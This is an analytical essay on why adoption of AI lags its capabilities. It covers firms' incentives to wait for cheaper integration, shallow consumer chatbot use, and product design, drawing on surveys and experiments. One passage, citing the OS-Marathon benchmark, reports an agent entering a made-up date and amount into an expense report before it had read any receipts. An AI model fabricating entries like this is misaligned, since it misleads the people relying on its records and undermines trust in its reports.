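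This kind of difference between workers is central to *Beyond Exposure* (Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues, 2026). In a representative survey of German employees, theoretical exposure to AI was only weakly related to workers' reported use of it. Exposure alone accounted for 14% of the variation in adoption between occupations.

Lindenlaub and colleagues argue that adoption depends on AI's comparative advantage, meaning whether it is profitable to use AI instead of a particular worker's unaided effort. They estimate how productive workers are relative to their pay, convert exposure scores into estimates of AI's productivity, and add the cost of using AI for each task. The resulting index accounts for almost 60% of the variation between occupations. It differs substantially from exposure for about 30% of workers.

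The improvement is impressive, but it partly follows from the method. Lindenlaub and colleagues infer the cost of using AI from the tasks for which workers do and don't adopt it, then use that cost to help explain adoption. As with the breakfast cereal, the inferred cost can include other reasons for not switching. Chatterji and colleagues describe the study as including the cost of verifying AI's output, but the inferred cost of using AI for a task would also be high if an employer had banned it or workers had never thought of trying it. The study is therefore good evidence that technical feasibility is a poor guide to adoption, but weaker evidence that verification is the main reason.

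In the United States, too, people doing similar work differ in whether they use AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that in most occupations and tasks where people use AI, fewer than half of the workers do so. A model's capability can't explain this by itself, since everyone in the occupation could use the same model. Differences in skill, checking time, habit or what employers allow could also play a part.

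Checking may take up a larger share of the total time as AI gets faster. Murray, writing for MIT's business school, reports that AI can already produce work faster than people can verify it. In the claims example, a decision that AI drafted instantly would still take 12 minutes to check.

### Why rapid progress can delay adoption

Progress in AI makes adoption more attractive, but firms that expect further progress may have reason to wait. The economist Nathan Rosenberg made the general argument in 1976 in *On technological expectations*. A firm that is slow to adopt a technology may be acting sensibly if it expects improvements, even if it looks irrational to an observer who assumes that the technology will stay as it is. Paul David, the historian of electrification, pointed out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that a promise of faster innovation can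 therefore slow adoption, because buyers fear that their new equipment will soon be obsolete.

In the insurer's case, integration costs $600,000 now and will cost $200,000 with the next generation, and the system would bring in $50,000 a month. Waiting pays if

months until the next generation < (cost now − cost later) / monthly gain

The break-even wait is $400,000 divided by $50,000 a month, or eight months. If the next generation is five months away, the insurer gives up $250,000 to save $400,000 and should wait. If it is a year away, waiting costs $600,000 and the insurer should start now, even though it knows the price will fall.

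The calculation assumes that an early system keeps working after the new release. If the insurer would have to rebuild it for the full $200,000 anyway, the $600,000 spent now buys a system that lasts only until the release, and the break-even point rises from eight months to twelve.

Uncertainty is another reason to wait. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by being able to decide after learning more. Suppose integration costs $600,000 whenever it is done, and the insurer sees an even chance of gaining $50,000 a month for three years and an even chance of gaining nothing. Going ahead now is worth $300,000 on average, net of the integration cost. But if the insurer could find out in six months whether the system works, waiting would be better. It would give up $150,000 in expected gains but avoid an even chance of wasting $600,000, an expected saving of $300,000.

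*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys models that develop this idea. In one, just announcing a new discovery can delay adoption of the current technology. In another, each firm wants the others to adopt first and reveal whether the technology is any good, and possibly nobody ever adopts it. But waiting is only useful if information arrives. The insurer would learn more from testing AI on a few hundred old claims than from spending six months watching competitors who are also waiting.

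### How long waiting can pay

Falling integration costs make waiting attractive at first, but each further wait saves less. Suppose a new generation appears every six months and cuts the cost of integration by two-thirds. Waiting for the first is worthwhile for the insurer because it saves $400,000 and costs $300,000 in lost gains. Waiting for the second would save only another $133,000 and cost another $300,000. A firm that stood to gain just $10,000 a month should wait for the second generation but not the third.

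Sensible waiting of this kind lasts six months to a year, and ChatGPT came out four years ago. Firms could wait much longer if their forecasts were too optimistic. If the new generation arrives and integration still costs $600,000, the insurer has lost $300,000 and faces the same choice as before. It may then decide to wait for the next release.

Low switching costs between AI models remove much of the remaining reason to wait. An insurer that wants a better model can build its connections now and replace the model later. In the theoretical models Hoppe describes, a firm that can adopt only once should require more than a positive expected return before adopting, and some extra caution is still sensible if it can switch a limited number of times. But the insurer can change AI models almost as often as it likes, so it risks wasting only the spending that is specific to today's systems.

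Models also change during big projects. At the current pace of progress, an insurer that begins a year-long integration today could launch it with a far more capable model than the one it started with. The insurer can also start early on the work that won't get much cheaper. In the hypothetical budget, doing the security review now costs $20,000 more than doing it later. If the review would otherwise delay the launch by two months, doing it early is worth $100,000.

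Competition creates pressure to adopt AI early, but a rival's adoption can slightly reduce a firm's reason to hurry. Suppose two insurers each earn $100,000 a month. If one adopts AI, it earns $150,000 and the other falls to $80,000. If both adopt, each earns $120,000. The first to adopt gains $50,000 a month, but the second gains only $40,000 by following. The second insurer is worse off because of its rival's move, yet its break-even wait rises from eight months to ten. These numbers fit the assumptions of a well-known model by Jennifer Reinganum, which Hoppe discusses, where the first adopter has the advantage.

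Early experience may be a stronger reason to start. Costa argues that patience is "the most expensive option available", because firms that learn to deploy AI now build an advantage that latecomers can't easily buy. He accepts that patience would be right if the models were the obstacle. The growth in use at existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers doesn't show that early starters ended up ahead. Experience with an old technology can also hold firms back. Hoppe cites work showing that practice makes the old technology cheaper to use, which reduces the benefit of replacing it. Staff who have spent years perfecting a manual process gain less from changing it.

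### Whether firms are actually waiting

Evidence from other technologies suggests that firms do act on expected improvements. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found empirical support for Rosenberg's argument. Hoppe's main example is the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking from 1949. No major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 and about 80% in 1980. One of the studies Hoppe surveys attributes such lags to firms waiting until the technology was sufficiently advanced. But an insurer can replace its AI model with little trouble, unlike a steelmaker that was stuck with an expensive plant because it chose too early.

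Nobody seems to have measured how many firms have postponed AI projects, or rebuilt finished ones, because of a new release. Firms' forecasts offer an indirect test, since firms that kept postponing their plans would keep using less AI than they had predicted. American firms did fall short of their forecasts in 2023, but adoption has since exceeded them. If expected improvements were a major obstacle to adoption, the shortfall should have grown as progress sped up.

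However, those forecasts cover any use of AI, and a firm can give employees chatbots while postponing a $600,000 integration. Waiting might therefore limit how deeply firms use AI more than whether they adopt it. To find out, researchers would have to survey firms about which integration projects they had put off, what they were waiting for, and whether they went ahead once it arrived.

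## Consumer habit: wide but shallow use

Consumers can use capable AI models for free and don't need approval from a budget committee or security department, yet most people who use chatbots use them lightly. Habit is one possible reason. A habit is something people do automatically in response to a familiar cue, such as opening a search engine when they have a question. The evidence that old habits keep people from using AI more is fairly weak. There is better evidence that people settle early into using AI for a few kinds of task and then change little.

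### Habit and the explanations it resembles

Suppose a man's dishwasher stops and shows an error code. He searches for the code online and reads three forum posts, although a chatbot on his phone could have explained the fault from a photograph. If he would have preferred the chatbot but didn't think of it, the reason he didn't use it is habit. If he thought of it but has more trust in people who have repaired the same machine, the reason is preference. If he doesn't know chatbots can read photographs, the reason is ignorance. His neighbour, whose appliances all work, may have no need to ask anything.

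These cases look alike in usage data but call for different responses. A reminder at the right moment would help with habit, and a demonstration would help with ignorance. Neither would do much for someone who prefers the forum or has nothing to ask.

To find out how long habits take to form, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to do something healthy after the same cue every day for 12 weeks, such as eating fruit with lunch. The volunteers rated how automatic the action felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

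automaticity = a − b × e^(−cx)

Here x is the day, a is the level at which the score settles, b is the distance from the starting score to that level, and c is how quickly the score approaches it. Early repetitions raise the score the most. Someone who starts at 3, settles at 36 and has a c of 0.04 reaches 95% of the final level in about 73 days.

The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people with enough data, and those 39 took between 18 and 254 days to reach the 95% mark. The longer times are projections, because the study lasted only 84 days. Missing a single day made no real difference.

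On this evidence, four years is plenty of time to form a habit of using AI, but only if the cue recurs often. The study required a daily cue. People dispute a bill or compare mortgages much less often, so each time they have to remember that AI could help. The volunteers had also chosen behaviours they wanted to adopt, and the study did not test how hard it is to replace an old habit.

Status quo bias is the tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Unlike habit, it can affect people who stop and think. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988. In their experiments, people deciding how to invest an imaginary inheritance were more likely to choose an option if the money was already in it.

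In 2006, John Gourville of Harvard Business School applied similar psychology to new products. Buyers feel losses more keenly than gains, so he argued that they overvalue the product they have by a factor of about three. Developers overvalue their new product by about as much, which makes a combined mismatch of about nine to one. These multiples are rules of thumb, and the argument fits chatbots only loosely. Someone who tries a chatbot gives up very little, since they can still use a search engine for free. Gourville's argument should apply better to an agent that takes over a person's email, because that person has to give up a way of working.

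### How often people use chatbots, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February, found that 49% used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) put use at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024. The second estimate is higher partly because it covers all generative AI and leaves out people over 64, few of whom use chatbots.

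Surveys disagree more about what share of users use AI daily. Pew's data put it at about half. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) puts it at a quarter, although nearly 90% of users report using generative AI every week. Question wording may explain much of the difference. Someone who uses a chatbot on most days could reasonably tell Pew "about once a day" but would have to say no if asked whether they use it every day.

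About four in ten American adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common purpose, and 38% of employed adults use them for work, according to Gottfried and colleagues. Only 13% get news from them, and one in ten uses them for emotional support.

Message data show a similar pattern. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified a representative sample of conversations with the consumer version of ChatGPT. National Review quotes its finding that writing made up 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and that about two-thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to change text the user had supplied. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about 10% of all messages and programming for 4.2%. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely at work as elsewhere to have ChatGPT produce something or carry out a task.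 Outside work, they still most often ask for information.

The best-known evidence that use is shallow comes from "Wrapped", a promotion in which OpenAI gave users statistics about their year. Evans concluded from it that 80% of users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or fewer than three a day. This figure rests on totals that users reported themselves, as a chart in *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2026) shows. People who publish their totals are unlikely to be typical, so the cut-off is approximate.

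Evans also infers that these users turn to ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, but that doesn't follow, because a thousand messages a year is 19 a week, enough for a short conversation almost every day. Someone who joined in November also counts as a light user for 2025, however much they have used ChatGPT since. One request to an agent can get more done than fifty chat messages. The figure is good evidence that ChatGPT was not central to most users' days in 2025, but we can't tell the reason from it.

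Evans adds that only 5% of ChatGPT's users were paying in early 2026. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, reports more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users in December, or roughly 8%. The subscriber total includes business plans, which the February count of 50 million left out. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives a separate February figure of more than 9 million paying business users. Adding them raises the earlier share to between 6% and 7%, so the share rose less than the 5% and 8% figures imply. Payment is also a poor measure of habit, because people use web search constantly without paying for it.

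### Search and shopping

Web search is the most obvious habit for AI to replace. Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of adults under 50 use chatbots to search for information, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those 65 and over. These figures don't show whether they now search the web less. Evans's slides include a September 2025 survey by the consultancy Bain that asked Americans of different ages whether they preferred search or generative AI. He thinks it shows people using AI alongside search more than instead of it, although he stresses that it is still early.

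A Slashdot summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's traffic in 2025 at 2.6 billion messages a day, about a fifth of Google's. But many of those messages were follow-up questions or requests to edit a text, which nobody would have typed into a search engine, so ChatGPT must have replaced considerably fewer than 2.6 billion searches a day.

People also brought their search habits to chatbots. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) analysed conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks at the start to 49% at the end. In a further 5% of tasks at the start, people were trying to reach a website, much as they would with a search box, and that share fell below 2%. Some of this is unsurprising because Copilot was attached to a search engine, but old habits there seem to have shaped how people used AI without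 stopping them from using it.

AI can also reach people who keep their old search habit. Six in ten American adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, according to Gottfried and colleagues, which is more than use chatbots. Majorities of those aged 18 to 64 read them, but far fewer of those 65 and over do. This fits the habit explanation well, because the summaries appear where people already look. But reading an unrequested paragraph also takes less effort than starting a conversation, so habit doesn't explain the whole difference. A person who reads the summary without clicking a link has replaced part of the old behaviour but would ordinarily still be counted as using a search engine.

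Shopping seems to have changed less. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, it accounted for 1.7% of light users' conversations and about 1% of heavier users'. At 1.7%, someone who has five conversations a week would have about four a year about shopping. Those figures are from 2024 and may well be out of date. Anthropic (2026) reports that product comparisons were among the personal queries that became more common on Claude between November 2025 and February 2026.

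A shopper can ask a chatbot which pushchair folds smallest and then order it from her usual shop, which already has her address and card details. AI has then added a step to her shopping without changing where she buys. She stays with the shop partly out of habit and partly because switching takes a little effort. Evans also doubts that shopping will move easily into chatbots, because retailers want to control the experience and keep their direct relationship with customers.

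### Faster than the computer or the internet

Consumers have in one sense taken up AI quickly. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 had used generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer after three. St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* explains that the comparison starts from the first mass-market version of each technology, which for the computer was the IBM PC. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* calculates that AI gained as many users in two years as mobile phones did in eight.

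These comparisons are uneven because the earlier technologies cost so much more to try. A household had to buy an expensive machine to use a personal computer at home, and usually had to pay for a connection to get online. ChatGPT was free and ran on phones and laptops that people already owned. If IBM had posted a free PC to every home in 1981, far more than 20% of people would have tried one within three years, and many of the machines would have ended up unused. The price also kept out people with only a passing interest, so early computer owners were probably more committed than early ChatGPT users. At work, where the employer paid for the computer, generative AI has spread only about as fast as the PC did.

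Other free online services are a fairer comparison, and ChatGPT has grown quickly even by their standards. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, ranked it among the fastest-growing online applications as it neared a billion weekly users in July 2026, although OpenAI had hoped to get there by the end of 2025. So free access can't fully explain its growth. Old habits evidently did not stop hundreds of millions of people from trying it, but they could still limit how much people do with it.

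### Whether use deepens with time

If old habits were the main cause of shallow use, people should use AI more the longer they have had it, as a new habit displaces the old one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) seems to show this. It follows a sample of people who opened accounts from October 2025 onwards. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task.

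The second of these results is weaker than it sounds, because the count of tasks is cumulative. Someone who tries six kinds of task in the first month and six more over the next five months has doubled her count, even if she now uses ChatGPT for only two of them.

The increase in messages is better evidence, but it depends on whether the average includes people who stopped using ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't explain. Suppose half of new users double their use and the other half quit. Average use stays the same if the calculation includes everybody, but doubles if it includes only those who stayed. ChatGPT also improved during those months, notably with a new image generator in April, so people may have used it more because it could do more.

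Hicke and Tomlinson found much less change. They followed about 12,000 Copilot users for up to six months and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. The complexity of messages rose by 6% to 10%, and the share of tasks completed rose by 2% at most. Differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large and existed from the start. People used Copilot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task by the last quarter.

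Copilot's users as a group changed about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. A rising average on a chatbot platform is therefore poor evidence that individual users have changed their habits. The study covers only one product in 2024, before agents were widespread, and individual changes in opposite directions could cancel out in its averages.

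In Anthropic's data, longer-standing Claude users do better, but not necessarily because of experience. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work. Their conversations also succeeded about 4 percentage points more often, after Anthropic adjusted for differences in task, model and country. Anthropic acknowledges that early adopters may already have been different when they signed up, and that people who got little from Claude have left the sample. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users stand out from the start, which makes pre-existing differences a serious possibility.

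According to the Slashdot summary, long-term users' daily activity had levelled off since June 2025, which suggests that their use had stopped deepening. But the study's data ended in July, so the plateau had lasted a few weeks at most, and it began around the time many students go on holiday.

The cohort evidence fits a different kind of habit, in which a new user finds two or three things that work, repeats them and stops exploring. Hicke and Tomlinson cite related research on another set of conversations, which found that people settle into a way of phrasing requests within their first three to five chats. Such habits could keep use shallow even among people with no attachment to search engines. But users would behave the same way if those two or three things were all they wanted.

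### Age and lack of interest

If habit explains the shallow use, young people should be the heaviest users, because they have had less time to form habits. The table combines Gottfried and colleagues' figures for any use with the daily figures in Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). Both sets of figures come from the same survey.

| Age | Use chatbots | Use them daily | Daily users as a share of users |
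|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 47% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 56% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 45% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 30% |

Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, but those who do are no more likely to use them daily than users aged 50 to 64. People in their thirties and forties use them most intensively, perhaps because more of them have office jobs. Evans notes that among American teenagers, too, far more use ChatGPT a few times a week at most than use it several times a day. Only the oldest group clearly fits the prediction, and many people in it are retired and have heard little about chatbots.

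Age is an imperfect test of habit, since today's 25-year-olds had already spent years using search engines when ChatGPT appeared. Some young adults may also be using AI less on principle, since nearly half of those under 30 expect it to harm society, a larger share than in any older group.

Non-users' own explanations suggest that they don't want or need chatbots. Six in ten told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason for not using them, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. But people are bad at explaining their own habits, because an automatic action involves no decision that they could report. Non-users may also sincerely say they aren't interested because they have never seen what a chatbot could do for them, which an empty chat box does little to show.

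A browser company could separate habit from preference by making a chatbot the default for a random group of users for three months and then restoring the search engine. People who had never thought of using a chatbot would have time to get used to it, and some would seek it out afterwards. Those who went straight back to searching probably preferred it all along.

### What shallow consumer use means for output

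Heavier personal use of AI would add little to measured output, because its benefits go mostly to households. Consumer habit therefore can't explain why most executives see no effect on productivity.

Light use matters for the companies paying for the data centres. If all 100 million of ChatGPT's subscribers paid $20 a month, they would bring in $24 billion a year. Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter was nearly five times that. Plan prices vary, but consumer subscriptions on this scale could cover only a small part of the investment. OpenAI is also turning to advertising, which Evans thinks is partly a way to give free users the most powerful models in the hope that they will use ChatGPT more. He doubts that a better model will help someone who can't think of anything to ask.

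People may also bring their habits from home to work. A claims handler who is used to asking a chatbot for facts might use it to look up a medical term but never think of giving it the whole file. Her employer can build AI into its claims software so that opening a file starts the analysis automatically, which makes her existing routine the cue for using AI. A chatbot company can't easily do the same for people at home.

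## The missing product: the argument that design is the bottleneck

Some critics of the AI industry believe that the capability overhang is mainly a failure of product design, because most people lack AI products designed for the tasks they do. A field experiment with start-ups supports part of their case, because firms with the same models did better once somebody showed them where AI could be useful. There is much less evidence that design in particular is what most users are missing.

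### The argument in premises

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models can already do much that people would value.
2. Better models alone do not lead typical users to do more.
3. A general chat box leaves users to discover uses for it and to judge its answers.
4. A product built for a particular task removes that work.
5. Therefore the scarce thing is product design.

People who think models can't yet do whole jobs reject the first premise. The second premise, that better models alone won't be enough, matters just as much, because otherwise a firm could wait for the next release.

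Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. An insurer could have an excellent claims tool and still leave it unused for a year while its lawyers argued about liability. The premises imply that wider use requires good design, but other requirements may also be unmet.

### From models to products

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made an early version of the argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good* (2024). People found many unexpected uses for ChatGPT when it came out, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this misled the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on models and neglected products. OpenAI took six months to release a ChatGPT app for the iPhone and eight months to release one for Android. Google and Microsoft instead rushed AI into everything they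 sold, without working out which products it would improve. All four companies acted as if asking a model to do a task could replace a product designed for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor listed five obstacles to good consumer products: cost, reliability, privacy, security and the user interface. Only the last is purely a matter of design. An AI travel agent that books the wrong destination one time in ten fails mainly because the model makes mistakes. A designer can have customers confirm the destination before they pay, but too many confirmations will annoy them. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected organisations to need a decade or more to fit AI into their work and train people, so they weren't claiming that better products would be enough.

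Evans is more interested in why users don't see what a model could do for them. His main example, in *Looking for AI use-cases* (2024), is VisiCalc, the first successful computer spreadsheet. Dan Bricklin had the idea when he saw a professor working through a spreadsheet on a blackboard. VisiCalc let accountants do a week's work in an afternoon, and they bought it as soon as they saw it, although the computer and accessories it needed cost about $12,000 in 2024 dollars. A lawyer might have been impressed and thought that her bookkeeper should see it, then gone back to work. She needed a word processor, which somebody else had to write.

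Evans felt like the lawyer when he first tried chatbots. They amazed him, but he couldn't find a use for them in his own work. In *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, a 2026 podcast, he compared software developers to the accountants and said that many other people were still puzzled.

The comparison is weak in one respect. The lawyer was right to ignore a computer without a word processor because it couldn't do her work, but a chatbot can already draft her letters, which she already recognises as a task. Evans's argument works better for tasks people don't think of as tasks. A lawyer may spend an hour a day copying dates from court notices into a calendar without considering that a machine could do it. Evans argues that most of what software has automated was like this, and that people didn't notice the problem until a company tried to sell them the solution.

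### The blank-screen problem

The blank-screen problem is that a person facing an empty chat box has to think of something to ask. Evans was making a related complaint by October 2023, which Willison quotes. A chat box accepts any request, but users have to remember which wordings work and what they did last week, much as people once memorised typed commands.

In his 2026 essay on OpenAI, Evans uses this problem to explain the overhang. He argues that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT in an ordinary week, it hasn't changed their lives, and that talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit a need. He thinks a better model might help these people, but that it is at least as likely that they are stuck at the blank screen or that a chatbot is the wrong product for what they need. He bases this judgement on low message counts, which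 would look the same if those people had little use for AI.

Evans also suggests why AI companies might be slow to produce the missing products. Their researchers decide what to work on, and the product team then has to find a use for whatever the researchers discover. He quotes Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of product, describing a researcher who brings her "something pretty cool" and asks how she will use it in chat. Bricklin, by contrast, started from a job he had watched someone do.

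In *AI, tools and transformation* (2026), Evans argues that most people aren't toolmakers, so they are unlikely to build the missing products themselves even though AI now writes software cheaply. A good divorce lawyer thinks about her clients and cases all day, not about what software could find documents faster. Cheaper code doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed that she needs a tool or doesn't know what it should do. Even among software companies, many successes came after half a dozen failed attempts at the same problem.

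The same essay weakens the claim that design is the only bottleneck. A new way of paying suppliers may affect 500 people in five departments, and whoever thought of it can't make them all change. Evans says the change takes a company decision and an 18-month sales process. That delay would remain even if the product were perfect from the start.

### What a product adds to a model

A designer can put knowledge about a task into a product so that users don't have to supply it. Buttons and menus show people what they can do and give the computer information about the problem. Evans once asked a chatbot how many elevator operators had worked in the United States each year. To answer, a human assistant would have needed to know that he wanted national figures, that the Census Bureau changes its job categories every few decades, and that old printed yearbooks were easier to search than the bureau's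 website. A tool for finding historical statistics could have that knowledge built in.

A clerk reconciling invoices has to check that each supplier's bill matches what her firm ordered. To show what a product can contribute, the table compares how she might do this with the same model in a chat box and in a purpose-built tool.

| | Chat box | Purpose-built tool |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She uploads the invoices and orders and explains the firm's rules every month | It reads both from the firm's records and applies saved rules |
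| Permissions | She has to judge which files she may upload | An administrator decides which files it can open, and it can't pay anyone |
| Defaults | She has to say how big a difference matters | It ignores differences below 1% unless she changes the setting |
| View of the work | A long written answer | A list of mismatches, each shown beside its order |
| Checking | She compares every line with the original | She opens only the invoices on the list |
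| Undoing | She hunts for the wrong entries she copied into the accounts | She reverses an approval, and a log records the change |

Suppose the firm gets 400 invoices a month, of which 20 don't match their orders, and the model misreads another 12. By hand, the clerk needs three minutes for each invoice, or 20 hours a month. With the chat box, she spends an hour preparing the files and two minutes checking each answer, because she can't tell which 12 the model misread. That comes to a little over 14 hours. These figures leave out the time she spends settling real disagreements with suppliers, which is the same either way.

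In the tool, the model reads each invoice and ordinary code compares the figures with the order. When the model misreads an amount, the figures usually don't match, so the mistake appears on her list. She has 32 invoices to look at, which takes about an hour. The tool makes most of the model's mistakes easy to find, even though the model is no more accurate than before.

The size of the firm matters too. The chat box takes an hour of preparation and then saves one minute per invoice, so a firm with fewer than 60 invoices a month would do better by hand. A clerk there who tried AI once would be sensible to give up. A clerk at the larger firm could get most of the tool's benefit by asking the chatbot to write a program that compares the figures, but she would then have designed the tool herself.

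An agent without a well-designed process can make a mistake early and keep going. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), a test of agents on long, repetitive computer tasks, one agent filling in an expense report clicked the receipt upload button before it had read any receipts, then entered a made-up date and amount. A tool could prevent this by requiring the agent to read the receipt before it opens the form.

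*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that when agents repeated the same tasks, their reliability depended partly on how the task was specified. A purpose-built tool can use a carefully tested specification every time, whereas a clerk may word her request differently each month.

A product can also hide the model. In *Building AI products* (2024), Evans describes tools designed for a narrow job, with their own buttons, such as a dashboard at the advertising company WPP that steers models towards a brand's tone of voice. He also expects companies to build models into software whose users never learn that AI is involved. He compares this to electric motors, which people buy as part of a drill or a washing machine rather than by the box. The comparison is limited, since factory owners needed a new layout as well as new machines.

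### Showing start-ups where AI fits

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) provides the best test of whether people struggle to find uses for AI. The paper defines the "mapping problem" as the difficulty of discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production. It reports a field experiment with 515 start-ups in a three-month programme run by the business school INSEAD.

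*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that all the start-ups had access to frontier models, credits to pay for them, and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Buteau's *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* reports that these workshops lasted an hour a week, and that the first group had 255 firms and the second 260. One case study described a company that had automated all eight steps of collecting payment from customers.

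The firms that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI than the other group, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to gain paying customers. They also had 1.9 times the revenue and sought 39.5% less outside capital.

Both groups had the same models, so a difference in model capability can't explain these results. The results strongly support the claim that people don't find the best uses unaided, especially because these founders had technical training and good reason to look. An ordinary office worker would probably have more trouble finding them.

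The size of the revenue gain is less certain. Only about a third of the start-ups had any revenue at the beginning, and the gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 in ten weeks, and a few like it could raise a group's average considerably. The firms also reported their own uses of AI, and founders who had spent weeks studying such uses may simply have become better at listing them.

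Buteau also reports an estimate that each additional use of AI raised revenue by 26%. The estimate assumes that the case studies raised revenue only by getting firms to use AI in more ways. But founders who study successful companies may also choose better customers or set better prices, which would make the estimate too high.

The experiment supports the missing-product argument only indirectly, because the researchers gave the founders examples instead of a product. If an hour of examples each week is enough, firms may need training more than better-designed products. A start-up's founder can also reorganise the company without asking anyone, whereas a manager in a large insurer could learn about the same uses and have no power to introduce them.

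### Studies that vary the tool

Few studies compare a chat box with a purpose-built product running the same model, and research on different ways of supplying AI gives mixed results. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which Dillon and colleagues (2025) gave workers AI built into their email, meeting and writing software. The workers saved time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they did more tasks or different ones. The experiment tested access to the built-in tool, so it can't show whether workers would have gained less from a chat box.

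Johnston and colleagues also describe a study by Yang and colleagues (2026) of two products from the AI company Perplexity, a search product and a more autonomous one called Computer. On matched tasks, Computer did more of the work and finished sooner. It also led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. The missing-product argument predicts these results, but a more autonomous product may use much more computing power for each request, so the benefit may not come from its design.

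Whether AI helps can depend on how it fits into someone's work. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) observed people doing realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis and design. Using AI as an aid within their existing way of working made them 24.3% more efficient. Using it to automate the work slowed them down by 17.7%, largely because they had to check and debug the results. People may have chosen automation for different kinds of work, so the comparison doesn't prove that automation caused the slowdown. But the time spent checking suggests that a product that made checking quicker could turn the loss of time into a gain.

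Giving an agent more ways to act doesn't necessarily help. *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, ran the same agent and model on 25 tasks with and without the ability to operate a browser. The agent passed eight (32%) each time. It could search the web either way, so operating a browser may have added little. An agent reconciling invoices has more to gain from extra access, because it can't start without the firm's records.

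### From chat to agents

OpenAI's agent Codex began as a tool for programmers but now handles documents, spreadsheets and other office work. Johnston and colleagues compared its use in June 2026 among people with personal accounts, OpenAI's own staff, and people at other organisations. OpenAI employs or paid all the researchers.

| | Personal accounts | Other organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
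| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Weekly Codex users who used a skill | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Weekly Codex users who never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined the use of agents, people with access to the same model would use them similarly, but their use differs far too much for that. Codex was also available to all three groups, so its design can't explain the differences either. OpenAI's staff know the models well, have no limits on their use, and get training and advice from colleagues. The missing product therefore seems to be only part of the explanation.

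Skills, which are reusable instructions for agents, let an organisation supply the context that a purpose-built tool would otherwise contain. A team can write down how it prepares a monthly report, and the agent will follow the same steps next time. The share of Codex users who used any skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March to 26.6% in June, partly through ready-made skills from OpenAI.

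Lawyers at OpenAI changed their habits much faster than Evans's example might suggest. In January 2026, Codex produced almost none of the text that the company's legal and recruiting staff got from AI. Its share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. At other organisations, the average legal user still got only 1.9% of their AI-generated text from Codex. OpenAI was both improving the tool and running training sessions during those months, so the rise can't be credited to either alone.

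The launch of a desktop app looks like a more direct test of design. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both started as command-line tools, which people use by typing instructions into a text window. Both companies released desktop apps for their agents in 2026, according to Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026). By June, Codex had more than 5 million weekly users, over six times as many as when its app came out in February, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). About a fifth were knowledge workers outside software development, a group growing more than three times as fast as developers.

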